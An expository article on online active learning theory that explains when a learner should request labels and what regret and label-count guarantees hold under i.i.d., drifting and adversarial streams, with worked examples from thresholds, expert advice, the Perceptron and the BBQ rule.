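# Online active learning without i.i.d. data: when to request a label, and what is guaranteed

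## The prediction task, the cost of labels, and what changes without i.i.d. data

Online active learning is the area of machine learning theory that studies algorithms that classify inputs one at a time, as they arrive, and pay for each correct label they request. Many papers call it selective sampling or label-efficient prediction. It is useful when inputs are cheap to collect but expert labels are expensive. Helmbold and Panizza (1997), in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, had speech recognition and text classification in mind. Cui, Mignacco and Mori (2026), in *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning*, use the example of medical diagnosis, where every patient needs an answer but further examinations cost too much to order for everyone.

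Much of the theory assumes that the inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. Under that assumption, a learner can sometimes learn from only a handful of labels in a stream of many thousands of inputs. Real streams often violate it because seasons change and spammers adapt to filters, and the learner may then be less accurate or need more labels. Whether the data are i.i.d. also matters for a question from 2016, which is whether a label request shows that past data do not determine the input's label.

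### One round of the protocol

The learner meets a stream of T inputs. Round t runs as follows.

1. An input xₜ arrives.
2. The learner predicts a label ŷₜ, which in the simplest case is 0 or 1.
3. The learner decides whether to request the true label yₜ.
4. If it requests, it pays and sees yₜ. If it does not, it sees nothing.
5. The learner updates its state with whatever it has seen.

In ordinary online learning, the learner receives the true label for free at the end of every round. Here it gets no feedback unless it pays for the label, so it cannot count all its mistakes. It also has no control over the inputs and can only decide whether to buy the label of each one as it arrives. In other models of active learning, the learner can choose inputs from a pool of unlabelled data or construct its own.

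Some papers change the second and third steps. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues, 2026), the learner can request a label instead of predicting, as when a support system passes a customer's question to a human. In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), the learner can abstain, written ⊥. The paper studies both the case where the label is then revealed and the case where it stays hidden.

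### Counting errors and counting labels

The label complexity of a learner is the number of labels it requests over the whole stream. Regret is its total loss minus the total loss of a comparison predictor f*, which each theorem has to name:

Regret = Σₜ loss(ŷₜ, yₜ) − Σₜ loss(f*(xₜ), yₜ).

Often f* is the best classifier in the learner's hypothesis class, the set of rules it considers. The problem is realizable if the rule that generates the labels belongs to this class. Then f* makes no mistakes, and if each wrong prediction has a loss of one, the regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes. With noisy labels, even f* makes mistakes, and the regret is only the learner's loss beyond that of f*.

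Papers differ on what counts as a mistake. For Helmbold and Panizza a mistake is a wrong prediction on a round without a request, since a learner that has asked can wait for the answer before acting. They reserve "total error" for all wrong predictions, requested or not. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) uses "mistake" in this wider sense. So does *Selective Sampling with Drift* (2014), which also stresses that wrong predictions count on the rounds where the label stays unknown. The two conventions obey

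mistakes ≤ total error ≤ mistakes + labels requested,

so the choice hardly matters when requests are few. When the learner requests a label in most rounds, it matters a great deal.

Mistakes and label requests have to be considered together. A learner that requests every label makes no mistakes in Helmbold and Panizza's sense, while one that never requests a label has a label complexity of zero but may keep making mistakes at the same rate forever. Helmbold and Panizza therefore treat the two counts as a two-dimensional loss. Cui and colleagues combine them into a single loss by assigning 1 to each mistake and Δ to each label, so the learner tries to keep mistakes + Δ × labels small. If Δ is above 1/2, a learner that considers only the current round never requests a label, because a coin-flip guess has an average loss of 1/2. Requesting one may still be worthwhile, since an early label can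 prevent many later mistakes.

The choice of measure can change which inputs are worth labeling. For linear classifiers and Gaussian i.i.d. inputs, Cui and colleagues derived the greedy policy for the running cost, which requests labels for the inputs closest to the current decision boundary. When only the error at the end of the stream counts and the label budget is fixed, the greedy policy requests labels for inputs at intermediate distances and skips both the closest and the farthest.

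### What can fail to be i.i.d.

A stream can violate the i.i.d. assumption in its inputs, its labels, or the rule that connects them, and a guarantee that holds under one violation may fail under another.

The harshest assumption about the inputs is that an adversary picks them. A bound that holds against the adversary holds for every stream. An oblivious adversary fixes its choices in advance, while an adaptive one reacts to what the learner has done. *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) notes that even in the realizable case, the adversary need not choose a labelling rule beforehand, as long as some hypothesis in the class fits all the labels at the end. *Selective Sampling and Active Learning from Single and Multiple Teachers*, by Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan, lets an adaptive adversary generate the inputs and bounds both regret and the number of label requests.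 *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) extends such results to general model classes. Both papers assume that the labels follow a probability model, which makes the learner's problem substantially easier.

Prediction with expert advice makes no assumption about how the labels are generated. The learner sees the forecasts of a given set of predictors and tries to do nearly as well as the best of them. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) studies this setting, and its survey of related work also describes another, in which the stream shifts between hidden domains.

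Milder departures from i.i.d. data keep some statistical regularity. In the model that Blanchard and colleagues study, an adversary inserts inputs into an otherwise i.i.d. stream but does not change the labelling rule. Under input drift, which Yang studies in *Active Learning with a Drifting Distribution*, the input distribution changes over time. Under concept drift, the correct labels change, so no fixed predictor is a fair standard, and *Selective Sampling with Drift* instead compares the learner with a sequence of classifiers. Hanneke and Yang (2021) study the i.i.d. baseline in *Toward a General Theory of Online Selective Sampling*.

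| Stream | Inputs | Labels | Usual comparison predictor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.i.d. | Fresh draws from one distribution | One fixed rule, with or without noise | Best classifier in the class | Hanneke and Yang |
| Adversarial inputs, perfect expert | Arbitrary | Those of one expert who never errs | That expert | Helmbold and Panizza |
| Adversarial inputs, modelled labels | Arbitrary | Random, from a model in a known class | Best prediction under the true model | Dekel and colleagues |
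| Adversarial labels | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Best expert in hindsight | *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* |
| Injected inputs | I.i.d. draws with arbitrary insertions | One fixed rule, no noise | The true rule | Blanchard and colleagues |
| Input drift | Draws from a changing distribution | One fixed rule, with or without noise | The best rule | Yang |
| Concept drift | Arbitrary | A rule that moves | A sequence of classifiers | *Selective Sampling with Drift* |

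### A threshold on [0,1] with i.i.d. inputs

Thresholds are the simplest nontrivial class. Each input x is a number between 0 and 1, and its label is 1 if x ≥ θ and 0 otherwise, where the learner does not know θ. The labels have no noise.

The version space is the set of hypotheses consistent with every label seen so far. For thresholds, let l be the largest input known to have label 0, and r the smallest known to have label 1. The version space then contains the thresholds between l and r. The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which two hypotheses in the version space give different labels, which for thresholds is the gap between l and r. As lecture notes from the University of Washington explain, the learner doesn't need to request labels outside this region, because the true hypothesis is in the version space and all the hypotheses there agree. CAL, a rule from a 1994 paper by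 Cohn and colleagues, requests a label exactly when the input falls inside the region. This argument assumes nothing about the distribution of the inputs, so in the realizable case CAL never errs on a label it doesn't request, whatever order the inputs arrive in.

The i.i.d. assumption is what makes the rule cheap. Suppose that t − 1 inputs, uniform on [0,1], have gone by. The learner knows all their labels, some from requests and the rest by inference. The probability that none of them lies within a distance u to the left of θ is (1 − u)ᵗ⁻¹, for u up to θ. Integrating over u gives the expected distance from θ back to l, which is at most 1/t. The same holds on the right. So the gap has an expected length of at most 2/t, and this length is also the probability that the next uniform input lands in it and triggers a request. Summed over the stream,

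expected labels ≤ 2(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) ≈ 2 ln T,

up to an additive constant. For T = 100,000 the leading term is 23.0, and the exact expectation with θ = 1/2 is 22.8. A stream ten times as long costs fewer than five labels more. If a request can replace the guess, there are no mistakes at all. Réveillard and colleagues prove a bound of about 4 ln T for two labels on the interval, with a rule that does not know which label belongs at which end and so also asks near 0 and near 1. Their lower bound confirms that logarithmic growth is unavoidable for any learner.

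The pair (23 labels, 0 mistakes) is one point on the curve that trades label requests against mistakes. Hanneke and Yang studied this curve for an i.i.d. stream, where the learner predicts every label and may then request it. They asked how few mistakes the learner can make for a given number of requests as T grows. They examined the optimal trade-off for VC classes in general and for several examples constructed to show particular features of it. They chose the online version because much less was known about it than about active learning from a pool, whose theory was by then fairly mature.

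Learning a threshold gives an example of such a curve. Suppose the learner follows CAL for the first n rounds, then stops requesting labels and uses the midpoint of the gap as its threshold. The midpoint misses θ by about 1/(2n) on average, so the learner makes about (T − n)/(2n) mistakes in the remaining T − n rounds. With T = 100,000, stopping after 1,000 rounds takes about 14 labels and leads to about 50 mistakes, while stopping after 100 rounds takes about 9 labels and leads to about 500. Mistakes therefore fall exponentially in the number of labels, by a factor of ten for every 4.6 labels. The learner could do better by skipping inputs in the gap until one falls near the middle, because that label roughly halves the gap. Helmbold and Panizza remark that such waiting is often feasible when inputs are drawn at random.

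The threshold makes the baseline look somewhat better than it is. Cui and colleagues point out that some known guarantees for selective sampling become vacuous when the inputs have many dimensions, even with i.i.d. data.

### The same threshold when the order changes

Suppose the same 100,000 numbers arrive in increasing order, as readings from a slowly warming sensor might. With θ = 1/2, about 50,000 of them have the label 0. Each of these is larger than every number already known to have the label 0, so it falls in the disagreement region, and CAL requests about 50,000 labels instead of 23. If anything, classification has become easier, since a learner that saw every label after predicting could predict 0 until the first 1 appeared and 1 afterward, making a single mistake.

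The learner can use fewer labels by requesting only every k-th disputed one, but it may then make up to k − 1 mistakes when the inputs pass θ between two requests. The number of labels multiplied by the number of possible mistakes stays near 50,000. With k = 224, the learner requests about 224 labels and makes at most 223 mistakes. With only 14 labels, it made about 50 mistakes in random order but can make more than 3,500 in sorted order. The increase is entirely due to labels being less informative in sorted order, where each one settles only the labels of inputs already seen. In random order, an input near θ appears early, and its label settles those of nearly all later inputs.

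An adversary that chooses the inputs can force more mistakes. Suppose the adversary draws θ uniformly from [0,1] before the first round and then always presents the midpoint of the interval that still contains θ, starting with 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, as in a binary search. Given all the earlier labels, θ is uniform on the remaining interval, so the two possible labels of its midpoint are equally likely. In each round the learner either requests the label or makes a mistake with probability 1/2. With L requests in T rounds, it therefore makes (T − L)/2 mistakes in expectation, which is almost 50,000 for L = 23 and T = 100,000. The position of each new midpoint reveals the previous label even if the learner didn't request it, but past labels don't help predict the next one. Réveillard and colleagues, who describe this construction, observe that the adversary is oblivious, so the failure does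 not depend on its reacting to the learner. If the learner predicts deterministically, an adaptive adversary could make its prediction wrong in every round where it doesn't request the label.

### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

Two measures of the size of a hypothesis class capture this difference. One is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set if it contains a hypothesis for every possible way of labelling the inputs in it. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because a single input can take either label, but for two inputs a < b, no threshold labels a with 1 and b with 0. A class is learnable from i.i.d. data exactly when its VC dimension is finite, a known result restated in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025).

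The Littlestone dimension uses a tree in place of the set. Each node holds an input, its two branches stand for the labels 0 and 1, and the next input may depend on the branch. The class shatters the tree if every path from top to bottom fits some hypothesis, and the Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest perfect tree that the class shatters. An adversary can force one error per level by walking down such a tree and always taking the branch that the learner did not predict. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) defines both the Littlestone and VC dimensions with these trees. The VC dimension also requires all nodes at the same depth to hold the same input, so it can never exceed the Littlestone dimension.

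Binary search is a tree of this kind, with 1/2 at the top, 1/4 and 3/4 below it, and infinitely many levels. Thresholds therefore have infinite Littlestone dimension, even though their VC dimension is 1. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) notes that for any class of infinite Littlestone dimension, an adversary can force regret that grows linearly in T, even in the realizable case. This obstacle would remain if labels were free. An active learner can avoid the mistakes, but only by requesting nearly every label.

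The adversary can force infinitely many mistakes only if the inputs have unlimited precision. If the inputs have 64 binary digits, the adversary's search ends after 64 rounds. More generally, if one of N hypotheses is right, a learner that sees every label and predicts with the majority of the version space (the hypotheses consistent with all labels so far) makes at most log₂ N mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses.

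That bound limits errors but not the number of labels needed, as Helmbold and Panizza showed with a simple class of experts. They divide the stream into 3L blocks of equal length and assign each block an expert that predicts 1 throughout that block and 0 everywhere else. The adversary picks one of these experts at random to be always right. A learner that sees every label could predict 0 until its first error, which would identify the chosen expert, so the class has Littlestone dimension 1. But a learner that follows the majority and requests at most L labels in expectation has at most a one in three chance of requesting a label during the block where the chosen expert predicts 1. If it requests none there, it errs throughout the block. Its expected number of mistakes is therefore at least 2T/(9L), which is 966 for 23 labels and T = 100,000.

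This class would require many labels even in random order, because a label of 0 eliminates only one expert. For thresholds, the order of the inputs alone removes the reduction in labels. A finite class still allows a useful guarantee in the adversarial case. Helmbold and Panizza's simplest algorithm requests a label with probability L/T whenever the version space is divided, however it is divided, and makes at most (T − L) log₂ N / L mistakes in expectation. That is within a factor of order log N of the lower bound, although mistakes now fall only in proportion to 1/L.

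## Random label requests when labels can be adversarial

Helmbold and Panizza's guarantee depends on an expert who never errs. Without one, the learner can't dismiss an expert after a single mistake, and it can't infer a label even when all the experts agree. *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) studies a learner that has no such expert and makes no assumptions about the labels. In each round, the learner flips a coin to decide whether to request the label. The coin flip doesn't depend on the input, so a request carries no information about whether the input is ambiguous.

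### The label-efficient forecaster

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe the algorithm in their textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006). Each of N experts starts with a weight of 1, and the learner chooses m, the average number of labels to request. Round t runs as follows.

1. The learner picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copies its prediction.
2. It flips a coin that comes up heads with probability ε = m/T.
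3. On heads, it requests the label and multiplies the weight of each expert i by exp(−ηℓᵢ/ε). Here ℓᵢ is 1 if expert i was wrong and 0 if it was right, and η is a learning rate.
4. On tails, it leaves the weights alone.

Dividing by ε is known as importance weighting. In effect the learner replaces the loss ℓᵢ with an estimate, which is ℓᵢ/ε on heads and 0 on tails. The expected value of the estimate is

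ε × ℓᵢ/ε + (1 − ε) × 0 = ℓᵢ,

so the estimate is unbiased. With ε = 1/10, each observed mistake counts as ten, which makes up on average for the mistakes the learner didn't see. The adversary may know everything about earlier rounds, but it has to fix the label before the coin lands.

The learner must choose at random when to request labels, because if it followed a fixed timetable, an adversary could make one expert look good in the requested rounds and be wrong in all the others.

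### Deriving the regret bound

The proof follows the total weight W of all the experts. Let Aᵢ be the sum of expert i's estimated losses. At the end of the stream, W is at least the weight of expert i alone, which is exp(−ηAᵢ). Since W started at N,

ln(W at the end / W at the start) ≥ −ηAᵢ − ln N.

Now let aₜ be the learner's own estimated loss in round t, averaged over its random choice of expert. The inequality e⁻ˣ ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 and the fact that no estimate exceeds 1/ε together limit the change in one round:

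ln(W after round t / W before it) ≤ −ηaₜ + (η²/2ε)aₜ.

Summing over the rounds and combining the two inequalities gives

Σₜ aₜ − Aᵢ ≤ (η/2ε) Σₜ aₜ + (ln N)/η.

In expectation the estimates turn into true losses, and the learner's total loss is at most T. Therefore

expected regret ≤ ηT/(2ε) + (ln N)/η.

The choice η = √(2ε ln N / T) makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes T√(2 ln N / m).

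For T = 100,000 and N = 100, the bound is about 960 if the learner requests every label and 3,035 if it requests 10,000. Requesting a tenth of the labels raises the bound by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. With 23 labels, which were enough for a threshold and i.i.d. inputs, the bound is about 63,300, which is more than the 50,000 mistakes that random guessing makes on average. *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors* (2025) applies exponential weights, under the name Hedge, to extremely limited label budgets. But the regret bound it quotes is for the classic framework, where the learner observes every expert's loss in every round, so it doesn't cover a learner that sees only a few labels.

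The bound limits only the average regret over the learner's coin flips. The textbook also proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most 2T√(ln N / m) + 6T√(ln(4N/δ) / m). With 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 22,300, seven times the bound on the average. To stay within 10,000 labels with that probability, the learner lowers ε from 0.1 to 0.097.

A learner can make its regret per round go to zero as the number of rounds T grows, even if the number of labels it requests grows only slightly faster than log T × log log T. Total regret can still become very large, because it only has to grow more slowly than T.

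### The matching lower bound

No learner can improve on the factor T/√m. To prove it, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use two experts, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. The labels are independent flips of a slightly biased coin, which shows 1 with probability either 1/2 + 1/(4√m) or 1/2 − 1/(4√m), and the learner doesn't know which. After m labels, the learner still predicts the less likely label with probability at least 0.28. Each such prediction adds an extra 1/(2√m) mistakes in expectation, for a total of at least 0.14 T/√m over T rounds.

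With 10,000 labels, the learner would have to distinguish a coin that shows 1 in 50.25% of flips from one that shows 1 in 49.75%. The lower bound is then 140 for T = 100,000, while the upper bound for two experts is 1,177. The bounds depend on T and m in the same way but differ by a factor of about eight. A similar construction for N experts adds a factor of √(log N).

The labels in this proof are i.i.d., so noise alone is enough to make the problem hard. The i.i.d. labels also make every round equally informative, so a learner that chooses its requests carefully does no better than one that requests labels at random.

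### Charging for each label

Suppose that a label costs as much as a mistake. The learner then wants to minimize

m + T√(2 ln N / m).

The sum of the number of labels and the regret bound is smallest at m = (T² ln N / 2)^(1/3). The regret bound is then exactly twice the number of labels, so the sum is 3(T² ln N / 2)^(1/3). For T = 100,000 and N = 100, that means 2,845 labels and a regret of at most 5,690, for a total of 8,535. The total would be 13,035 with 10,000 labels and 100,960 with all 100,000.

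The best total therefore grows as T^(2/3). A stream ten times as long has a total 4.6 times as large, compared with 3.2 times when labels are free. Since the lower bound also falls only as 1/√m, no choice of m gives a smaller power of T. The total is also proportional to the cube root of the price of a label, so cutting the price to an eighth only halves the total.

This is consistent with the binary search from the previous section because the two results use different comparison predictors. Réveillard and colleagues show that if each request counts toward the loss, the search forces a total loss that grows linearly in T, but they compare the learner with the true threshold, which never errs. If the experts are instead 100 fixed thresholds on a grid, the adversary's midpoints soon all fall between two neighbouring thresholds. From then on, each expert always predicts the same label, while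 the true labels are fair coin flips. Even the best expert makes almost 50,000 mistakes, so a learner with small regret can still do no better than guessing.

A more powerful kind of request can reduce the regret further. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), the learner can ask for the best action before it acts, so a request prevents a mistake as well as providing information. If the learner gets feedback only from k such requests, the best possible regret is of order min(T/√k, T²/k²). The second term is smaller once k exceeds T^(2/3), which is about 2,150 for T = 100,000. With 10,000 requests, and leaving out constants, the second term is 100 and the first is 1,000. But k + T²/k² is also smallest when k is of order T^(2/3), so if each request adds a fixed amount to the loss, the smallest possible total of regret and request losses still grows as T^(2/3).

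### A request probability based on the margin

A fixed coin spends as many labels on easy inputs as on hard ones. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*, made the coin depend on the input. Their learner is a Perceptron, a linear classifier with a weight vector w that starts at zero. It predicts the label +1 if w·x is positive and −1 otherwise. It then requests the label with probability

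b/(b + |w·x|),

where |w·x| is the margin and b is a positive parameter. With b = 1, it always requests the label at a margin of 0, half the time at a margin of 1 and a tenth of the time at a margin of 9. If the label reveals a mistake, the learner adds yx to w. Otherwise it leaves w unchanged.

It might seem dangerous to skip inputs with a large margin, since the learner could be confidently wrong about them for a long time. The proof shows why this doesn't increase the bound on mistakes. Suppose that some vector u separates the data, so that y(u·x) ≥ γ for every example, and let X be the length of the longest input. Consider the squared distance between w and the vector αu, with α = (2b + X²)/(2γ). Every mistake that the learner observes reduces this distance by at least 2(b + |w·x|). The distance starts at α²‖u‖² and can't fall below zero, so

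the sum of (b + |w·x|) over the observed mistakes ≤ α²‖u‖²/2.

The learner observes a mistake with probability b/(b + |w·x|), so each mistake contributes exactly b to the left side in expectation. A mistake with larger |w·x| is less likely to be observed but moves w further towards αu when it is, and the two effects cancel out. With b = X²/2, the expected number of mistakes, including unobserved ones, is at most (‖u‖X/γ)², the classic bound for a Perceptron that sees every label. If u and the longest input both have length 1 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 100 mistakes for a stream of any length. When the data aren't separable, the bound has additional terms for the examples that u fails to separate by γ.

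The best b depends on the stream, which the learner doesn't know in advance. An adaptive version increases b with the square root of the number of updates so far, so the learner requests more labels when the problem is hard. This version achieves a bound of the same form without prior knowledge of the stream.

The theorem gives the number of labels only as the sum of the request probabilities, which could be close to T. To test whether the rule saves labels in practice, Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni ran it on 40,000 Reuters news stories in chronological order, with one binary task for each of the 50 most frequent categories. They compared it with requesting each label with a fixed probability, at seven request rates between 29.2% and 71.8%. The margin rule had a higher F-measure (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), and its advantage was largest at low rates. Over a wide range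 of b, the number of labels fell considerably while performance hardly changed. The adaptive version did slightly worse than a fixed b, so its advantage is mainly theoretical.

The margin measures only the size of the current score. It does not include the confidence width, which is the most that the predictions of still-plausible models can differ on the input.

### A request probability based on disagreement among experts

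A learner with a set of experts can base its label requests on how much the experts disagree. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven looked for the smallest request probability that would give the learner the same regret bound as one that sees every label.

They began with the case in which one expert never makes a mistake. The learner discards every expert that has made an observed mistake and follows the majority of the rest. If the minority makes up a share s of the remaining experts, the learner requests the label with probability 1/log₂(1/s). This probability is 1 for an even split, 1/2 when a quarter of the experts dissent, and about 0.15 when one in a hundred does. If all agree, the learner doesn't request the label. With N experts, the expected number of mistakes is at most log₂ N, or 6.6 for 100 experts, which is the same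 bound as when the learner sees every label. The learner requests at most N − 1 labels, because each request eliminates at least one expert and the perfect expert always remains.

The rule works well on the block example from the previous section, in which each of 69 experts predicts 1 in its own block and 0 elsewhere. At the start of a block, the rule takes about six rounds to request a label. If the label shows that the block's expert was wrong, the rule discards that expert, and the remaining experts agree for the rest of the block. The rule requests about 35 labels on average and makes at most about six mistakes, while a majority learner limited to 23 labels makes at least 966 mistakes. But discarding experts is safe only if one of them is perfect, since a single noisy label could eliminate the best expert.

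Without a perfect expert, the learner returns to exponential weights. Let A be the weighted share of the experts that predict 1. The learner predicts 1 with probability A and requests the label with probability

min(4A(1 − A) + η/3, 1).

With η = √(8 ln N / T), the expected regret is at most √(T ln N / 2), which is 480 for T = 100,000 and N = 100. This is half the earlier figure of 960 because the analysis is sharper. Because of the term η/3, the learner makes at least 640 requests on average, even if the experts always agree.

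The learner needs fewer labels when one expert is consistently better than the rest. Castro and colleagues assume that, in each round and whatever has happened before, the best expert's expected loss is lower than every other expert's by at least a gap g. Under this assumption, the learner needs roughly √T/g² labels, up to logarithmic factors. However, the constants in the theorem are so large that for T = 100,000 and N = 100, the bound on the number of labels is below T only if g is greater than about 0.55. With g = 0.1, the stream would have to be about 160 million rounds long for the bound to be below T.

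Their simulations gave more favourable results. They drew 50,000 i.i.d. inputs uniformly from [0,1], used 225 thresholds as experts, and made the labels noisiest near the true threshold. Over 500 runs, the regret was only slightly higher than when the learner saw every label, even though it requested far fewer labels than there were rounds. In one setting, the probability of label 1 rose linearly with the input, passing through 1/2 at the threshold. Excess error per round then fell roughly as 1/(number of labels), which is the best possible rate even for a learner that chooses its own inputs. A learner that takes labels at random can achieve only (number of labels)^(−2/3). The regret bounds are too loose to explain this result, and it is not evidence about performance on adversarial streams.

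### Choosing among pre-trained classifiers

The experts can also be pre-trained classifiers. For example, a company may have trained several classifiers on data from different periods and want to know which one works best today. *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (Karimi, Rausch and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm for this problem called Model Picker. It predicts with exponential weights and recommends the classifier with the largest weight.

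For each possible label c, Model Picker computes v, the share of the total weight held by classifiers that would be wrong if c were true. The variance of the loss is then v(1 − v), and missing the update would add regret in proportion to this variance. Model Picker requests the label with probability equal to the largest variance over all possible labels, subject to a minimum that shrinks over time, except that the probability is zero if all the classifiers agree.

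Model Picker's expected regret is at most 2√(2T ln N) on any stream, or 1,919 for T = 100,000 and N = 100. Since such a variance never exceeds 1/4, it requests at most about 25,000 labels in expectation. A fixed coin with 25,000 labels has exactly the same regret bound. Model Picker's worst case is therefore no better than the coin's, and any saving in labels comes from rounds where most of the weight is on one answer.

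The number of labels saved depends on how accurate the best classifier is. Karimi and colleagues prove that if this classifier makes M mistakes and is clearly better than random guessing, the expected number of labels is at most 5√(T ln N) + 2M. This bound is about 3,400 labels for a perfect classifier and 13,400 for one with a 5% error rate. Above an error rate of about 11%, the limit of 25,000 is the stronger guarantee.

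In experiments, Model Picker found the best of 102 ImageNet classifiers with 90% confidence after requesting 13% of the labels. To reach confidence levels between 92% and 97%, it needed fewer labels than the best competing method on all four datasets, by a factor of 2.5 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 1.7 on gas sensor data and 1.2 on an emotion detection dataset. The competing methods were adapted from rules designed for other tasks. A grid search tuned every method's request rate to meet the same label budget.

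These savings don't show how well the algorithm performs against an adversary, because Karimi and colleagues drew each stream i.i.d. from a pool of test examples. Even for the gas sensors, whose readings drift over the months, the drift was between the training and test data, not within the stream.

### Labels requested in the worst case

By the lower bound, a learner that keeps its regret of order √T on every stream must request a number of labels proportional to T on some streams. This applies to adaptive rules too, though they differ in how many labels they request. The table uses T = 100,000 and N = 100.

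| Rule | Guarantee on any stream that meets the condition | Condition | Labels in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed coin, ε = 0.1 | Regret ≤ 3,035 | None | 10,000 on average |
| Disagreement, perfect expert | At most 6.6 mistakes on average | One expert never errs | 99 |
| Disagreement, no perfect expert | Regret ≤ 480 | None | 100,000 |
| Model Picker | Regret ≤ 1,919 | None | About 25,000 on average |
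| Margin-based Perceptron | At most (‖u‖X/γ)² mistakes on average | Data separable by γ | 100,000 |

When no expert is guaranteed to be perfect, a simple stream can force the disagreement rule to request every label. Half the experts always predict 0, the other half always predict 1, and the labels alternate between 0 and 1. The two halves have equal total weight again after every two rounds, so A stays close to 1/2 and the request probability stays at 1.

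If every label in the stream is −1, the Perceptron requests all 100,000 labels without making a mistake. Its weight vector starts at zero, so the first margin is zero. When the margin is zero, the learner predicts −1 and requests the label. The prediction is correct, so the learner doesn't update its weights, and the next margin is also zero.

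## Requests based on confidence in a linear model

The margin-based Perceptron can waste labels because its rule ignores how many similar inputs came before. To avoid this, a learner needs a bound on how far off its prediction could be, which requires an assumption about the labels. The usual assumption for linear classifiers specifies how the labels depend on the inputs but still lets an adversary choose every input.

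### Labels from a noisy linear rule

Each input x is a vector of d numbers with length at most 1, and its label y is +1 or −1. An unknown vector u, also of length at most 1, sets the probabilities:

P(y = +1 given x) = (1 + u·x)/2.

The expected label is Δ = u·x. When Δ = 0.6, the label is +1 with probability 0.8, and when Δ = 0, both labels are equally likely. The best possible prediction is the sign of Δ, which serves as the comparison predictor. The margin |Δ| is the difference between the probabilities of the two labels.

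Under this assumption the adversary chooses the input but doesn't control the noise in its label. An input's label has the same distribution whether or not the learner requests it, so, unlike the label-efficient forecaster, the learner doesn't have to request labels at random. Once the learner has enough labels in one direction, it can determine the sign of Δ for all later inputs in that direction and safely skip their labels.

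Difficult inputs also add little regret, because predicting the wrong sign adds exactly |Δ| to the expected regret and |Δ| is small near the decision boundary. Suppose an adversary runs a binary search for the boundary along an arc of one radian on the unit circle. Its k-th input lies within 2⁻ᵏ radians of the boundary, so |Δ| is at most 2⁻ᵏ. Even a learner that gets every sign wrong has a total regret of at most 1, whereas the same search on a noiseless threshold forced almost 50,000 mistakes.

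### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

The learner estimates u by regularized least squares. If it has requested the labels of x₁, …, xₙ and now meets x, it computes

A = I + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ + xxᵀ and w = A⁻¹(y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ),

where I is the identity matrix, and predicts the sign of w·x. The matrix I pulls the estimate towards zero as long as there are few labels. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona (2009), in *Robust Bounds for Classification via Selective Sampling*, base their requests on the statistic

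r = xᵀA⁻¹x,

which is large when x points in a direction where the learner has few labels.

Suppose inputs are two-dimensional and have length 1, and the learner has 99 labelled inputs, all along the first axis. If the next input also lies on the first axis, A's entry for that axis is 1 + 99 + 1 = 101, and r = 1/101. If it lies on the second axis, the entry for that axis is 1 + 1 = 2, and r = 1/2. If it lies halfway between the axes, r is about 0.34.

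The estimate w·x can differ from Δ because of bias, which comes from the pull towards zero, and noise in the labels. The bias is at most √r + r, and the noise exceeds ε with probability at most 2exp(−ε²/(2r)). On the first axis, the noise therefore exceeds 0.3 with probability at most about 2%. On the second axis, the same formula gives a bound above 1, which is uninformative, and the learner's estimate is zero whatever u is.

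An adversary can't keep presenting unfamiliar inputs forever. When the learner adds a labelled input to A, the determinant of A grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r), so its logarithm rises by at least r. But N inputs of length at most 1 can't raise the determinant above (1 + N/d)ᵈ. Therefore

the sum of r over the requested inputs ≤ d ln(1 + N/d).

If a learner in two dimensions requests labels only when r is above 0.1, this inequality becomes N/10 < 2 ln(1 + N/2), which fails for every N above 72, so the learner never requests more than 72 labels, however long the stream is. If an adversary chooses only points on the two axes, the learner requests only 16.

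### The BBQ rule

BBQ (Bound on Bias Query) requests the label in round t when r > t^(−κ), where κ is a parameter between 0 and 1. Neither side depends on the labels, so the inputs alone determine when BBQ requests one. It may request the label of an unfamiliar input even when its current estimate strongly favours one answer, and it stops requesting labels in a familiar direction even when those labels are nearly random.

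Suppose κ = 1/2 and every input lies on the first axis. BBQ then requests its 99th label in round 10,001 and would not request another until round 10,202. If the adversary instead switches to the second axis after round 10,001, BBQ requests the labels of the next 99 inputs. A learner that had used all its label requests at the start of the stream would have none left for the second axis. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that an adversary can always defeat such a learner by presenting uninformative inputs first.

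The regret bound has to allow for rounds in which the label is close to a coin flip. Let T_ε be the number of rounds with |Δ| below ε. The adversary controls this count, since it can place as many inputs as it likes near the boundary, but each wrong sign in those rounds adds less than ε to the regret. For any fixed κ above zero, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ min over ε of { εT_ε + O(1/ε^(2/κ) + (d/ε²) ln T) },

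labels requested = O(d T^κ ln T).

The minimum is over all ε between 0 and 1, and the learner doesn't need to know which ε is best. A larger κ means more labels and less regret. At κ = 1 the limit on labels exceeds T, so it doesn't restrict the number of requests.

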